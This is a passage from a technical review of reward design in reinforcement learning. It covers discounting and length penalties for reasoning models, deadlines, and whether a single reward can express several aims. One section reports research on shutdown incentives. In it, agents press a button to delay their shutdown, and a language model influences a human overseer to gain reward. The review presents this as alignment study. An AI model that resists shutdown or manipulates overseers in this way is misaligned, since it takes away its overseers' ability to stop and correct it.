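Two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, were trained on one collection of problems and tested on four others. Phi-4's answers became 33% to 43% shorter and Qwen's 14% to 22% shorter. Both models lost a little accuracy on olympiad problems (1.24 and 0.37 points) and gained on the other three tests. Phi-4 rose from 51% to 61% on AMC 2023, a school competition. The theorem doesn't predict such gains, since no discount can raise the success probability above the best that undiscounted training could in principle reach. The undiscounted models may have been some way from that best, or shorter reasoning may carry over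 better to new problems, which Ayoub and colleagues leave as an open question. Some of the gains are also very small in absolute terms, such as Phi-4's rise on AIME 2025 from 14.00% to 19.33%, a difference of eight answers out of 150.

They tried several values of the discount factor γ for each model and dataset, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's, and reported the one with the shortest answers. The matching accuracies therefore show only that a harmless discount existed for each of these models. Someone with a new model would have to find one by trial. They recommend a bisection search, lowering γ until training accuracy begins to dip. Each step of that search is another training run, so this is the same retuning that goal bonuses require.

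### An accuracy loss that the discount cannot explain

Ayoub and colleagues also varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, setting 1 − γ to 0, 1 × 10⁻⁷, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. Stronger discounts gave shorter answers but could lower accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the trade-off in their theory, where a γ too far below 1 favours short attempts that are less likely to succeed.

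The numbers do not fit that explanation well. Answers in this experiment were limited to 1,536 tokens, and even at the strongest discount setting, a correct answer of that length kept more than 99.9% of its reward. By the bound above, the policy with the best discounted return could be at most 0.08 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate policy. The paper's chart marks accuracy in whole percentage points, so a loss large enough to show on it must come mostly from how the model learned.

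A likely cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) examined a few months earlier. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If every answer in a group is correct, the scores differ only because the answers differ in length, and the division magnifies those differences however small they are. In Arora and Zanette's example, the penalised rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, where α is the strength of the penalty. The shortest answer then gets a normalised score of √3, about 1.73, whatever the value of α. When they trained a model this way, answers shrank quickly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left out the division.

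This can't fully explain the Qwen3 sweep, because under full normalisation the strength of the discount would not have mattered on questions the model always answered correctly. But it shows that the trade-off a designer writes into the reward may differ greatly from the one the training algorithm applies.

### Length penalties in other reasoning models

Most work on shortening a model's reasoning uses an explicit length penalty instead of a discount. Arora and Zanette penalise length only in correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 − α × f, where f rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer compared with other correct answers to the same question. Since α is below 1, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

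They prove that the best policy under this reward has perfect accuracy, assuming the model can learn to answer every question correctly every time. This assumption removes the conflict, much as the classical theory does by requiring a policy that is certain to reach the goal. When the short route is risky, the long route scores higher only if α is below a threshold. That threshold is about 0.2 if the correct answers come equally from the short and long routes, which makes f about 0.27 for the short answers and 0.73 for the long ones. Because f depends on relative length, the threshold stays the same if the long route takes 200 steps. This is an advantage over a fixed γ, although the threshold still changes with the gap in success probability.

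They tested four penalty strengths on two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At α = 0.1, the larger model's answers to MATH problems shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. At α = 0.2, answers to AIME competition problems shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. Performance dropped more at the strongest penalty, α = 0.4, which they attribute to answers shrinking faster than the model could adapt.

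*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the length of every answer, right or wrong, which resembles a per-step penalty. It multiplies the length penalty by the share of sampled answers to that question that were correct. If the model solves a question once in 16 attempts, the penalty per token is a sixteenth of what it is on a question the model always solves. This weakens the incentive to give up on hard questions, though a failed attempt still incurs some penalty.

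They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, with this penalty and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. On MATH problems, the average answer length fell from 2,326 tokens to 646 and accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems, the length fell from 3,906 to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. The limit probably helped the penalised model on AIME, since the original was using nearly all the tokens allowed and many of its answers must have been cut short. At their chosen setting, even a 16,384-token answer lost less than 0.002 of its reward to the penalty, which again suggests that the training algorithm was magnifying small differences.

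The shorter answers also contained less checking. Xiang and colleagues counted phrases associated with different kinds of reasoning. Verification phrases fell from 7.1 per answer to 2.4 and signs of backtracking from 34.9 to 13.3, while overall length roughly halved. The lost checking did little harm on these benchmarks, which covered only mathematics. The loss might matter more to a user whose problem is unlike the training set.

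The right penalty strength also depends on the model. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model could shorten its reasoning on GSM8K far more than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, which they attribute to the problems being too easy for the larger model. They also warn that a very high penalty can push the reward for a long correct answer towards zero, so the model gains almost nothing by being right.

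Several teams have added safeguards against such failures. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of Light-R1 limited the reward for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training, and Su and Cardie adjust the penalty during training based on the model's accuracy. Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *LEASH* that fixed penalties are hard to tune and cannot keep up as a model's abilities change.

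Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) made the most systematic comparison so far in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three small models under several length-control methods, varying the strength of each method and keeping the rest of the training the same. They tested all three models on four mathematics benchmarks and one of them on two coding benchmarks as well. Accuracy often rose with answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when trained without a length penalty, which produced answers of more than 12,000 tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised setting.

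Nohara and colleagues traced the fall in accuracy at long lengths to growing disagreement among a model's answers to the same question. As reasoning got longer, the model's most frequent answer was correct on more questions, but individual answers differed from it more often. The best length therefore depends on what counts as success. The medium-length model may be better for a user who asks once, and the longer one may be better for a user who samples many answers and takes a vote. Nohara and colleagues conclude that the best penalty strength varies with both the method and the model, and that finding it still takes a manual search.

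*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that earlier losses in accuracy came from poor optimisation, not from a lack of sophisticated penalties. It used the crudest penalty, cutting answers off at a maximum length, but changed how training normalises rewards, along with other settings. Answers became more than 70% shorter, and accuracy exceeded that of all the earlier methods in the comparison. This fits the Qwen3 sweep and Arora and Zanette's normalisation result. Better optimisation doesn't remove the trade-off in the two-route example, though, because the faster policy there is less reliable and even a perfect optimiser would choose it at γ = 0.99.

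## What changes when there is a deadline?

With a deadline, a designer no longer has to choose a penalty for each step. The agent only has to maximise P(T ≤ H), the chance of reaching the goal by step H. If a parcel has to catch the evening train, for example, it matters only whether the parcel arrives in time, not how early or late it is.

A planner with an exact model can find the best policy by working backwards from the deadline. Let V(s, k) be the highest chance of reaching the goal from state s with k steps left. At the goal, V is 1 however much time remains. In every other state V(s, 0) is 0, because time has run out. For k of 1 or more:

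V(s, k) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, k − 1)

The planner computes the values with one step left, then with two, and so on up to H. It needs no step cost, bonus, penalty or discount factor. Dead ends cause no trouble, because their value is 0 at every k and the calculation always stops after H rounds.

For the two routes, this calculation reproduces the switch from the direct route to the long one at H = 20. If the designer is unsure of the deadline but knows it will fall at step 5 or later, the direct route has the higher chance of success whenever the probability of a deadline before step 20 is above 10%.

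With 4 steps left, every action scores 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid the dead end. A designer who wants the robot to return undamaged has to specify that separately.

### Why the agent needs a clock

Suppose a robot reaches the fork between the two routes with either 22 or 12 steps left, with equal probability. If it can see the time, it takes the long route in the first case and the direct route in the second, and succeeds 95% of the time. If it can't, its best option is always to take the direct route, which succeeds 90% of the time. Always taking the long route succeeds only half the time, and tossing a coin gives a success rate in between. With discounting, which amounts to a cut-off at a random time, the robot needs no clock because the chance of interruption is the same at every step.

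Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, built a small driving problem in which the right amount of risk changes from step to step. A car is stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 chance of a collision that ends the run. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Applying the recursion to the last two places, with no discounting, gives these best actions and chances of success:

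| Steps left | One place from the exit | Two places from the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtake, 0.80 | No chance |
| 2 | Queue, 0.90 | Overtake, 0.64 |
| 3 | Queue, 0.95 | Overtake, 0.784 |
| 4 | Queue, 0.975 | Queue, 0.867 |

A driver one place from the exit should overtake only on the last step, while a driver two places away should start taking risks with three steps left. No rule based on position alone can produce this behavior. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the problem with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The agents that received the remaining time as an input learned to adjust their risks correctly, while the others settled on inferior habits that varied between training runs.

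If the deadline is always the same, the agent only needs to know how much time has passed, which it could count for itself. If the deadline varies, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Agents that learn to reach many different goals can also take the number of steps allowed as an input. Timed reward machines include deadlines in a formal description of the task.

### Deadlines and training cut-offs

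Engineers also stop training runs after a fixed number of time steps on tasks that have no deadline. A robot that should walk indefinitely may train in runs of 300 time steps, because frequent restarts give it more varied experience. Planning and control theorists had long known that a real deadline makes the best policy depend on time. Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked this, even when designing popular benchmarks. They argued that deadlines and training cut-offs need opposite treatment.

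The difference lies in how the agent updates its estimates. Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping: after a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, they move the estimated value of s towards r plus the discounted estimate for s′. At a real deadline nothing more can be earned, so the target should be r alone. Everywhere else, the estimate for s′ should depend on the time left:

target = r + γ × v(s′, time left after the step)

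At a training cut-off, the task would have continued if the engineer had not stopped it. The target should therefore still include the value of the last state, and the agent needs no clock:

target = r + γ × v(s′)

The target is r alone only when the task itself ends, for example at the goal or in a crash.

Pardo and colleagues tested this on a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and runs stopped after three steps. A standard learner, with no clock and no bootstrapping at the cut-off, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. That policy is suboptimal whether or not the task really has a three-step limit. With a clock, the agent went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was, which is best when the limit is real. With bootstrapping at the cut-off instead, the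 agent learned to go to the 50-point goal from everywhere, which is best when there is no limit.

They then compared PPO with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, most with limits of 1,000 steps. The clock improved performance and stability on many of them. It helped most when rewards were not discounted, where agents without a clock often failed badly. In one task, a one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward learned, when given a clock, to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is the right behaviour if the task ends after 300 steps, but it would be a bad habit in a robot that has to keep going.

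Bootstrapping at the cut-off had similarly large effects on tasks without a deadline. The hopping robot trained in runs of 200 steps but could keep hopping for at least a million. In another task, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. It trained in runs of 50 steps, usually enough for a single target, but when tested over 1,000 steps it reached far more targets than the standard version.

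The last experiment gave the agent −1 per step until arrival, the reward many designers would write for a goal with time pressure. It had no discount and a cut-off at 200 steps. The agent learned partly from a store of its past experience. Zhang and Sutton had found in 2017 that learning in this task deteriorated quickly as the store grew. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result, then showed that the size of the store hardly mattered if the agent bootstrapped at the cut-off. An agent runs out of time less often as it improves, so old records of runs ending at the cut-off become misleading.

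Agents that aren't given the time still often perform well. Pardo and colleagues suggest this may be because the limit is too long to matter, because heavy discounting hides the effect of not knowing the time, or because the agent can infer the time from something else, such as how far it has travelled.

### How a cut-off penalises failure

A training cut-off also acts as a hidden failure penalty if step costs continue in the dead end. With a cost of 1 per step, no goal bonus and a cut-off at step N, the direct route has an average cost of

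0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × N = 4.5 + 0.1 × N

The long route incurs a penalty of 20, which is lower than the risky route's expected penalty only when N is above 155. An engineer who stops runs at 100 steps therefore trains the agent to take the risky route, while stopping them at 200 trains it to take the safe one, though the engineer may regard the limit as a technical setting. If reaching the goal earns a bonus R, the long route is better when R + N > 155.

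Bootstrapping at the cut-off removes the dependence on N, but the designer still has to decide how heavily to penalize failure. Without discounting, the dead end's estimated value falls without limit. With γ = 0.99, it settles at −100. The direct route then has an expected discounted cost of 14.4, compared with 18.2 for the long route, so the agent again chooses the direct route despite the risk. If the task has a real deadline, the designer can avoid these problems by dropping the step cost, giving a reward of 1 for arrival by step H, and letting the agent observe the current time step.

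### Token budgets for language models

For a reasoning model the equivalent of a deadline is a limit on tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the limit in the question, by adding an instruction to think for a stated number of tokens. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with requested lengths drawn at random from 100 to 4,000 tokens. In the first version, the reward was

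(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

An answer 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than requested therefore scores 0.3 lower. A correct answer that misses the requested length by more than about 3,300 tokens scores below a wrong answer of exactly that length.

This is closer to an appointment than a deadline, since arriving early also costs something. The second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

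0.5 + α × (limit − actual length)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer that uses the whole budget earns 0.5, one that finishes 1,667 tokens early earns 1, and one that overruns by 1,667 earns nothing. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this gradual slope over a hard limit because the training algorithm needs differences in reward to learn from.

The slope brings back the trade-off between speed and success that a pure deadline avoids. Suppose the limit is 3,000 tokens, and a model can either answer in 1,000 tokens and be right 60% of the time or use all 3,000 and always be right. The short answer earns 0.6 on average and the long one 0.5. Under P(T ≤ H), the long answer would score 1 and the short one 0.6. The reported results show no overall loss of accuracy, however, since L1-Max matched a version of the same model trained without length targets.

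On mathematics problems, the first version's average length was within about 3% of the requested length, though answers that are too long and too short can cancel out in that measure. On other subjects, which were not in the training, the error was 20% to 40%. Aggarwal and Welleck also compared their models with S1, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit, or inserts "Wait" if the model stops too soon. At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their models were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate. A model that is given its budget can plan a shorter argument, while S1 often stops the reasoning halfway through. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a later use of both rewards, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

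Most training runs also have a maximum answer length that the model isn't given, and developers usually mark an answer that reaches it as wrong. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, notes that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. It first excluded unfinished answers from the training signal, which raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 36%. Another change brought the score to 38%, and adding a graded length penalty then raised it to 41%. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 after the penalty.

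Excluding unfinished answers resembles bootstrapping at a cut-off, because neither treats an interruption as a failure. But the algorithm here doesn't estimate values, so it cannot credit an unfinished answer with the reward it might have gone on to earn. Exclusion alone also doesn't penalise a model for running past the limit, which the graded penalty corrects. The developers added their changes one after another, so the gains might have been different in another order.

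A deadline can also limit the number of actions. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes language-model agents that test security by trying to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer, and judges them mainly by success within 20 rounds. Before reinforcement learning, the agent succeeded in 76% of runs. A plain reward for success raised this to 88% at the best point in training, and adding either a bonus for using fewer rounds or a penalty for cost raised it to 90%. With a deadline of five rounds, the agent trained with the round bonus succeeded 80% of the time and the one trained with the cost penalty 67%, but by 20 rounds they were level.

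The round bonus looked worse after longer training. By the end, success on held-out tasks was 75% with the bonus and 83% without it. When the reward also included the cost charge, success was 79% with the bonus and 87% without it. Each figure comes from only 100 runs, so one 8-point gap could easily be chance, but two are less likely to be. Agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar exploits before they had any evidence that these would work, and this habit transferred poorly to new machines. Success on the training tasks stayed high throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the decline.

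### When the agent can move the deadline

All of this assumes that the agent cannot change the deadline. Suppose H is 10 in the two-route example, but the agent can press a button that extends it to 20. Pressing the button raises its chance of success from 0.9 to 1, so an agent that maximises P(T ≤ H) will press it. Some AI safety researchers worry about a more serious version of this problem, in which a capable agent resists being switched off because it could achieve more by running for longer.

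Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a reward meant to remove this incentive. They call it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory's length is the time until the agent is shut down. They tested it in gridworlds, which are small grids of squares where an agent moves about collecting coins. The agent runs through the same grid many times, and in run number i a coin of value c earns

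λ^(a − (i − 1)/n) × c / m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, n is the number of lengths available, and a is how many earlier runs in the series had that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length, so a short run that collects everything within reach scores as well as a long run that does so. The other factor lowers the reward for a length that the agent has used often. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, if the agent's first run was long, its next reward is multiplied by 0.95 for another long run and by 1.05 for a short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, then collect as much as possible in the time available.

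In the main gridworld used to test DReST, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. Agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button and collected a coin worth 3 points. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, taking the 3-point coin when they did and a 2-point coin when they didn't.

The value of m may be hard to calculate in a realistic task, so Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m in another grid, where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin of varying value. The agents still mixed lengths moderately for values from 0.1 to 10. The researchers measured this by entropy, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a fixed choice, and counted anything above 0.5 as a success. An agent that picks the same length 89% of the time still scores 0.5.

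*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks and to grids that the agents had not seen in training. The agents received the time until shutdown as an input. On the new grids, agents trained with DReST collected 74% of the coin value available at their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents under two learning algorithms. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that the DReST agents' random choices protected them from overfitting. They also used DReST to train a small language model on written versions of the task. When the model could influence a human overseer to gain a higher expected reward, it did so on 47% of prompts, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward.

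A later post, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether two larger models would accept lower scores for a better chance of delaying shutdown. In one example, a model is writing a speech that will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 40% chance of late shutdown. The model can raise that chance to 70%, but the effort lowers both scores by 1. Its expected score would rise from 6.0 to 6.5, even though the speech would be worse whether shutdown came early or late. DReST training reduced the average probability of choosing the delay from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. These were multiple-choice questions about imaginary jobs, so they are weak evidence about how an agent with real control over its own shutdown would behave.

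Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that longer runs are often better because they let the agent do more good, and that DReST makes the agent ignore this. He points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the agent presses the button only half the time no matter how much more it could collect by pressing it. In the two-route example with the extendable deadline, a DReST agent would succeed 95% of the time instead of every time. Thorstad also doubts that the case for dangerous shutdown resistance is strong enough to justify this loss. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. They chose it because an agent that collects the most coins overall must prefer longer runs, and they want to remove that preference. They also argue that in an uncertain world a DReST agent would behave like someone who cannot affect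 when they will die and makes the best of whatever time there is, though they have yet to test how well it would pursue its goals.

Designers who want speed also need to take care with DReST. Thornley and colleagues note that an ordinary discount factor can still make the agent prefer to finish a task sooner. This works if the run continues after the agent reaches the goal, because early and late arrivals then belong to runs of the same length. If the run ends on arrival, the 5-step and 20-step routes produce runs of different lengths, and DReST would train the agent to choose between them at random.

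## Can any reward function express these aims?

Every reward so far has needed tuning to the task. Depending on the aim, this is either because designers keep choosing unsuitable numbers or because no single reward can express what they want.

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that whatever people mean by a goal or purpose, an agent can pursue it by maximising the expected sum of a single number that it receives at each step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, but treats it as a useful organising idea that holds only under certain conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out those conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

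### Five axioms

They start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s about choices between gambles. Here an outcome is a complete run, and each policy is a gamble over runs. The theorem describes when someone can give every outcome a number, called its utility, and rank all gambles by their average utility. This works exactly when the person's preferences satisfy four axioms:

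- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C, however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then with some coin a toss between A and C is exactly as good as B.

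These axioms already guarantee a reward of a kind, because a designer could pay the agent at each step for the change in utility that the step brings. But that payment may depend on everything that has happened in the run, while standard learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. Putting the same step t in front of two runs must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

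u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where h is the rest of the run and r(t) is the reward for step t. The discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step.

The five aims fare differently:

| Aim | Can an expected sum of rewards express it? |
|---|---|
| Highest success probability | Yes, with 1 for reaching the goal and no discount |
| Least expected time | Yes, with −1 per step and no discount, if success is certain |
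| On-time arrival | Yes, if the state includes the time left |
| Success first | It can select the best policy in a finite problem, but cannot rank all policies |
| Success floor | No, even if the reward can depend on the whole run |

Maximizing success probability requires a discount factor of exactly 1. Suppose a robot goes through a doorway with probability 0.0001 at each step and otherwise waits. It will get through eventually, so its success probability is 1. But with γ = 0.99, its expected return is only about 0.01, while a policy that succeeds half the time on its first step returns 0.495. A higher γ would rank these two policies correctly but would fail for a robot that moves even less often. If the chance of moving falls to zero, the success probability jumps from 1 to 0. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and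 colleagues, 2023) shows that no discounted reward can reproduce that jump, because expected discounted return always changes continuously with the policy.

### Success first breaks the continuity axiom

Let A be reaching the goal in 1 step for certain, B reaching it in 2 steps for certain, and C never reaching it. Under success first, A is better than B and B is better than C. If continuity held, there would be some probability q at which a gamble that gives A with probability q, and C otherwise, was exactly as good as B. At q = 1 the gamble is A, which is better than B. At any q below 1, even 0.999999, the gamble is worse than B because it can fail and B cannot. No q makes the two equally good, so continuity fails and no utility function for complete runs can represent success first.

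Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give "reach the goal first, minimise time second" as a common practical case of such preferences. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem. If preferences satisfy the other three axioms, average utility can still rank gambles, but each utility may be a list of numbers. The lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so a later number matters only when all the earlier ones are equal. Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the lists must be, but Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough when a single outcome is infinitely bad, meaning that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble that avoids it.

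Here failure is the infinitely bad outcome. A failed run gets the pair (−1, 0), and a run that succeeds after T steps gets (0, −T). The direct route averages (−0.1, −4.5) and the long route averages (0, −20). The long route is better because its first entry, 0, is higher than −0.1.

The time score can also be calculated step by step, with each step subtracting the chance that the run will succeed. The direct route therefore loses 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. Failing quickly brings no advantage under this score, whereas it did with a goal bonus. Of the two policies that showed this problem earlier, the one that succeeds in 19 steps now scores −17.1 and the one that succeeds in 20 scores −18, so they rank as the success-first aim requires.

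No formula can combine success probability and expected time into one number that preserves their lexicographic ordering. Subramani and colleagues prove that some lexicographic orderings have no real-valued representation, even if the designer can assign each policy any score by hand. Adding a 30-step route that always succeeds turns the two-route example into such a case. An agent that chooses randomly among the three routes can achieve any success probability from 0.9 to 1, and a range of expected times for each probability in between. Each of those probabilities would need its own separate interval of scores. This is impossible because there are uncountably many such probabilities and the number line can contain only countably many separate intervals.

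### Choosing the best policy and ranking the rest

This seems to conflict with the earlier result that a large enough goal bonus puts success first in any finite set of policies. The difference is that policies with random choices form an infinite set. Suppose an agent takes the direct route with probability x and the 20-step route otherwise. For any x above zero it sometimes fails, so under success first it is worse than an agent that always takes the 30-step route. A goal bonus R produces the same ranking only if

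R − 30 > R × (1 − 0.1x) − 20 + 15x

which means R > 150 + 100/x. The bonus must exceed 250 for x = 1 and 10,150 for x = 0.01, and no bonus is large enough for every x. Yet any bonus above 150 makes the 20-step route the best policy of all. The reward goes wrong only in ranking inferior policies against each other.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If a single discounted reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies that depends on several rewards, then a fixed weighted sum of those rewards also reproduces it. No such sum reproduces the success-first ranking, except in degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards already rank every policy the same way. Skalse and Abate accept that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes it optimal. But they argue that the whole ranking matters, because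 training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to distinguish between the imperfect policies that training produces.

The argument is sound in general but matters less in this example. With a bonus of 10,150, the reward ranks the random policy differently from the success-first ordering only when that policy fails less than once in a thousand runs. A designer could narrow this range further with a larger bonus, but training would be noisier.

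There is another way to get success first from a single reward. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high at every horizon beyond some point. Apply this to a cost of 1 per step that continues forever after a failure. The long route is then ahead at every horizon beyond step 155, as it was with a training cut-off. For a horizon of n steps, the average cost of any policy approaches

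p × L + (1 − p) × n

For large n, the policy with the higher p always has the lower cost, and if two policies have the same p, the one with the lower L has the lower cost. This is the success-first ordering. It doesn't contradict the continuity argument, because the step cost gives every finite run an ordinary utility, and continuity fails only when the comparison includes infinite runs.

A learning algorithm still has to stop at some finite horizon or use a discount. With a finite horizon, it ranks the random policy below the 30-step route only if the horizon exceeds 155 + 100/x steps, so no finite horizon is long enough for every comparison.

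### Deadlines need a larger state

On-time arrival satisfies the four original axioms, because P(T ≤ H) is the average of a utility that is 1 for runs that arrive in time and 0 for the rest. It violates the fifth, because the same step can need two different values of γ. Suppose H = 10 and the agent can wait for one step before it sets off. A run that would have arrived at step 5 still arrives in time after the wait and keeps its whole advantage over a failed run, so γ for waiting would have to be 1. A run that would have arrived at step 10 is now late and loses the whole advantage, so γ would have to be 0. If the state includes the time left, these become two different steps, and the backward calculation for deadlines applies.

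In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found similar failures in a broader study. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs. Their example of an ordering of runs includes time limits: reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or at least reach a subgoal in under 20. They prove that, under each definition, some task has no Markov reward. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. A reward that depends only on the agent's position and latest move is the same whether or not that move matches the one before. Including the previous move in the state would solve this. Bowling and colleagues note that many of these counterexamples violate only the fifth axiom, so a Markov reward can express those tasks if the state is enlarged.

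A designer also needs a larger state to change how the penalty for delay grows. Suppose the second hour of lateness should add a larger penalty than the first, so that a run of T steps has a total penalty of T². This ranks runs in the same order as a constant penalty per step. But Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with a discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their returns can differ only by rescaling and adding a constant. Rescaling T and adding a constant cannot give T², so no Markov reward on the original state produces the squared penalty. If the state includes a clock, the designer can penalize the first step by 1, the second by 3, the third by 5 and so on, without a discount.

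### A success floor is not an expected sum

Remembering more does not help with conditional time to goal, because L is the average of T, with failed runs counted as 0, divided by p. Both that average and p are expected sums of rewards, but dividing one by the other breaks the independence axiom. Suppose the success floor is 0.9, so both routes are allowed and the direct route is better, with L = 5 against 20. Now let a fair coin decide whether the agent reaches the fork. On heads it chooses a route as before, and on tails it has to take a 400-step detour that always succeeds. L becomes 212.9 if the agent takes the direct route on heads and 210 if it takes the long route, so the long route is now better. Failures on the direct route remove quick runs from the average, which gives the slow detours more weight. The best choice at the fork therefore depends on a detour that the agent has already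 avoided. Planners can optimise such a ratio, but not by maximising one fixed reward.

The floor causes a separate problem. If the floor is 0.95, the direct route alone is not allowed, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the routes succeeds exactly 95% of the time. Its L is 12.9, which is better than the long route's 20. No expected sum of rewards can rank the coin toss above both routes, because its return is always the average of theirs.

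If the aim is to minimise average steps over all runs, the only goal bonus that could have the same effect as a floor of 0.95 is the earlier threshold of 150. At that bonus, both routes and every possible coin toss between them tie, so the agent has no reason to pick the fair coin. The threshold also rises with the length of the long route, although the floor stays the same.

Subramani and colleagues prove that the difficulty remains even when the designer can score each complete run in any way. They consider the aim of making a particular run happen with at least a set probability, such as 0.5, with no preference for going higher. If the designer scores that run above the others, the agent still gains by raising the run's probability past 0.5. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to reach 0.5.

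Shakerinava and colleagues point out that these differences affect what kind of policy is best. Lexicographic aims break only continuity, and with discounting, some deterministic policy is still the best from every starting state. Constrained aims such as a success floor also break independence, so the best policy may have to choose actions at random and may depend on where the agent is likely to start.

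Designers can also set a minimum for each of several rewards and accept any policy that meets them all. For example, they might require a success probability of at least 0.95 and an average of at most 25 steps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some choice of rewards and minimums picks out that set, which a single reward cannot always do.

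### Known problems and new ones

The case for a single reward is strongest when the designer has one finite problem and knows it well. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it first calculates how often each one visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then solves a set of linear inequalities for rewards that give the acceptable policies a higher return than the others. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

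They tried it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies put caution well ahead of speed, so next to the fire the agent was to move in a safe direction and rely on slips to make progress. An agent trained on the calculated reward quickly learned one of these policies. An agent trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour. In a separate test on random problems, most with four states and three actions, nearly every setting included some sets of acceptable policies that no reward could express.

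The algorithm doesn't remove the need to retune, since the designer must already know the environment and which policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This resembles Freire and Delgado's result that any fixed failure penalty favours the less successful policy in some problem.

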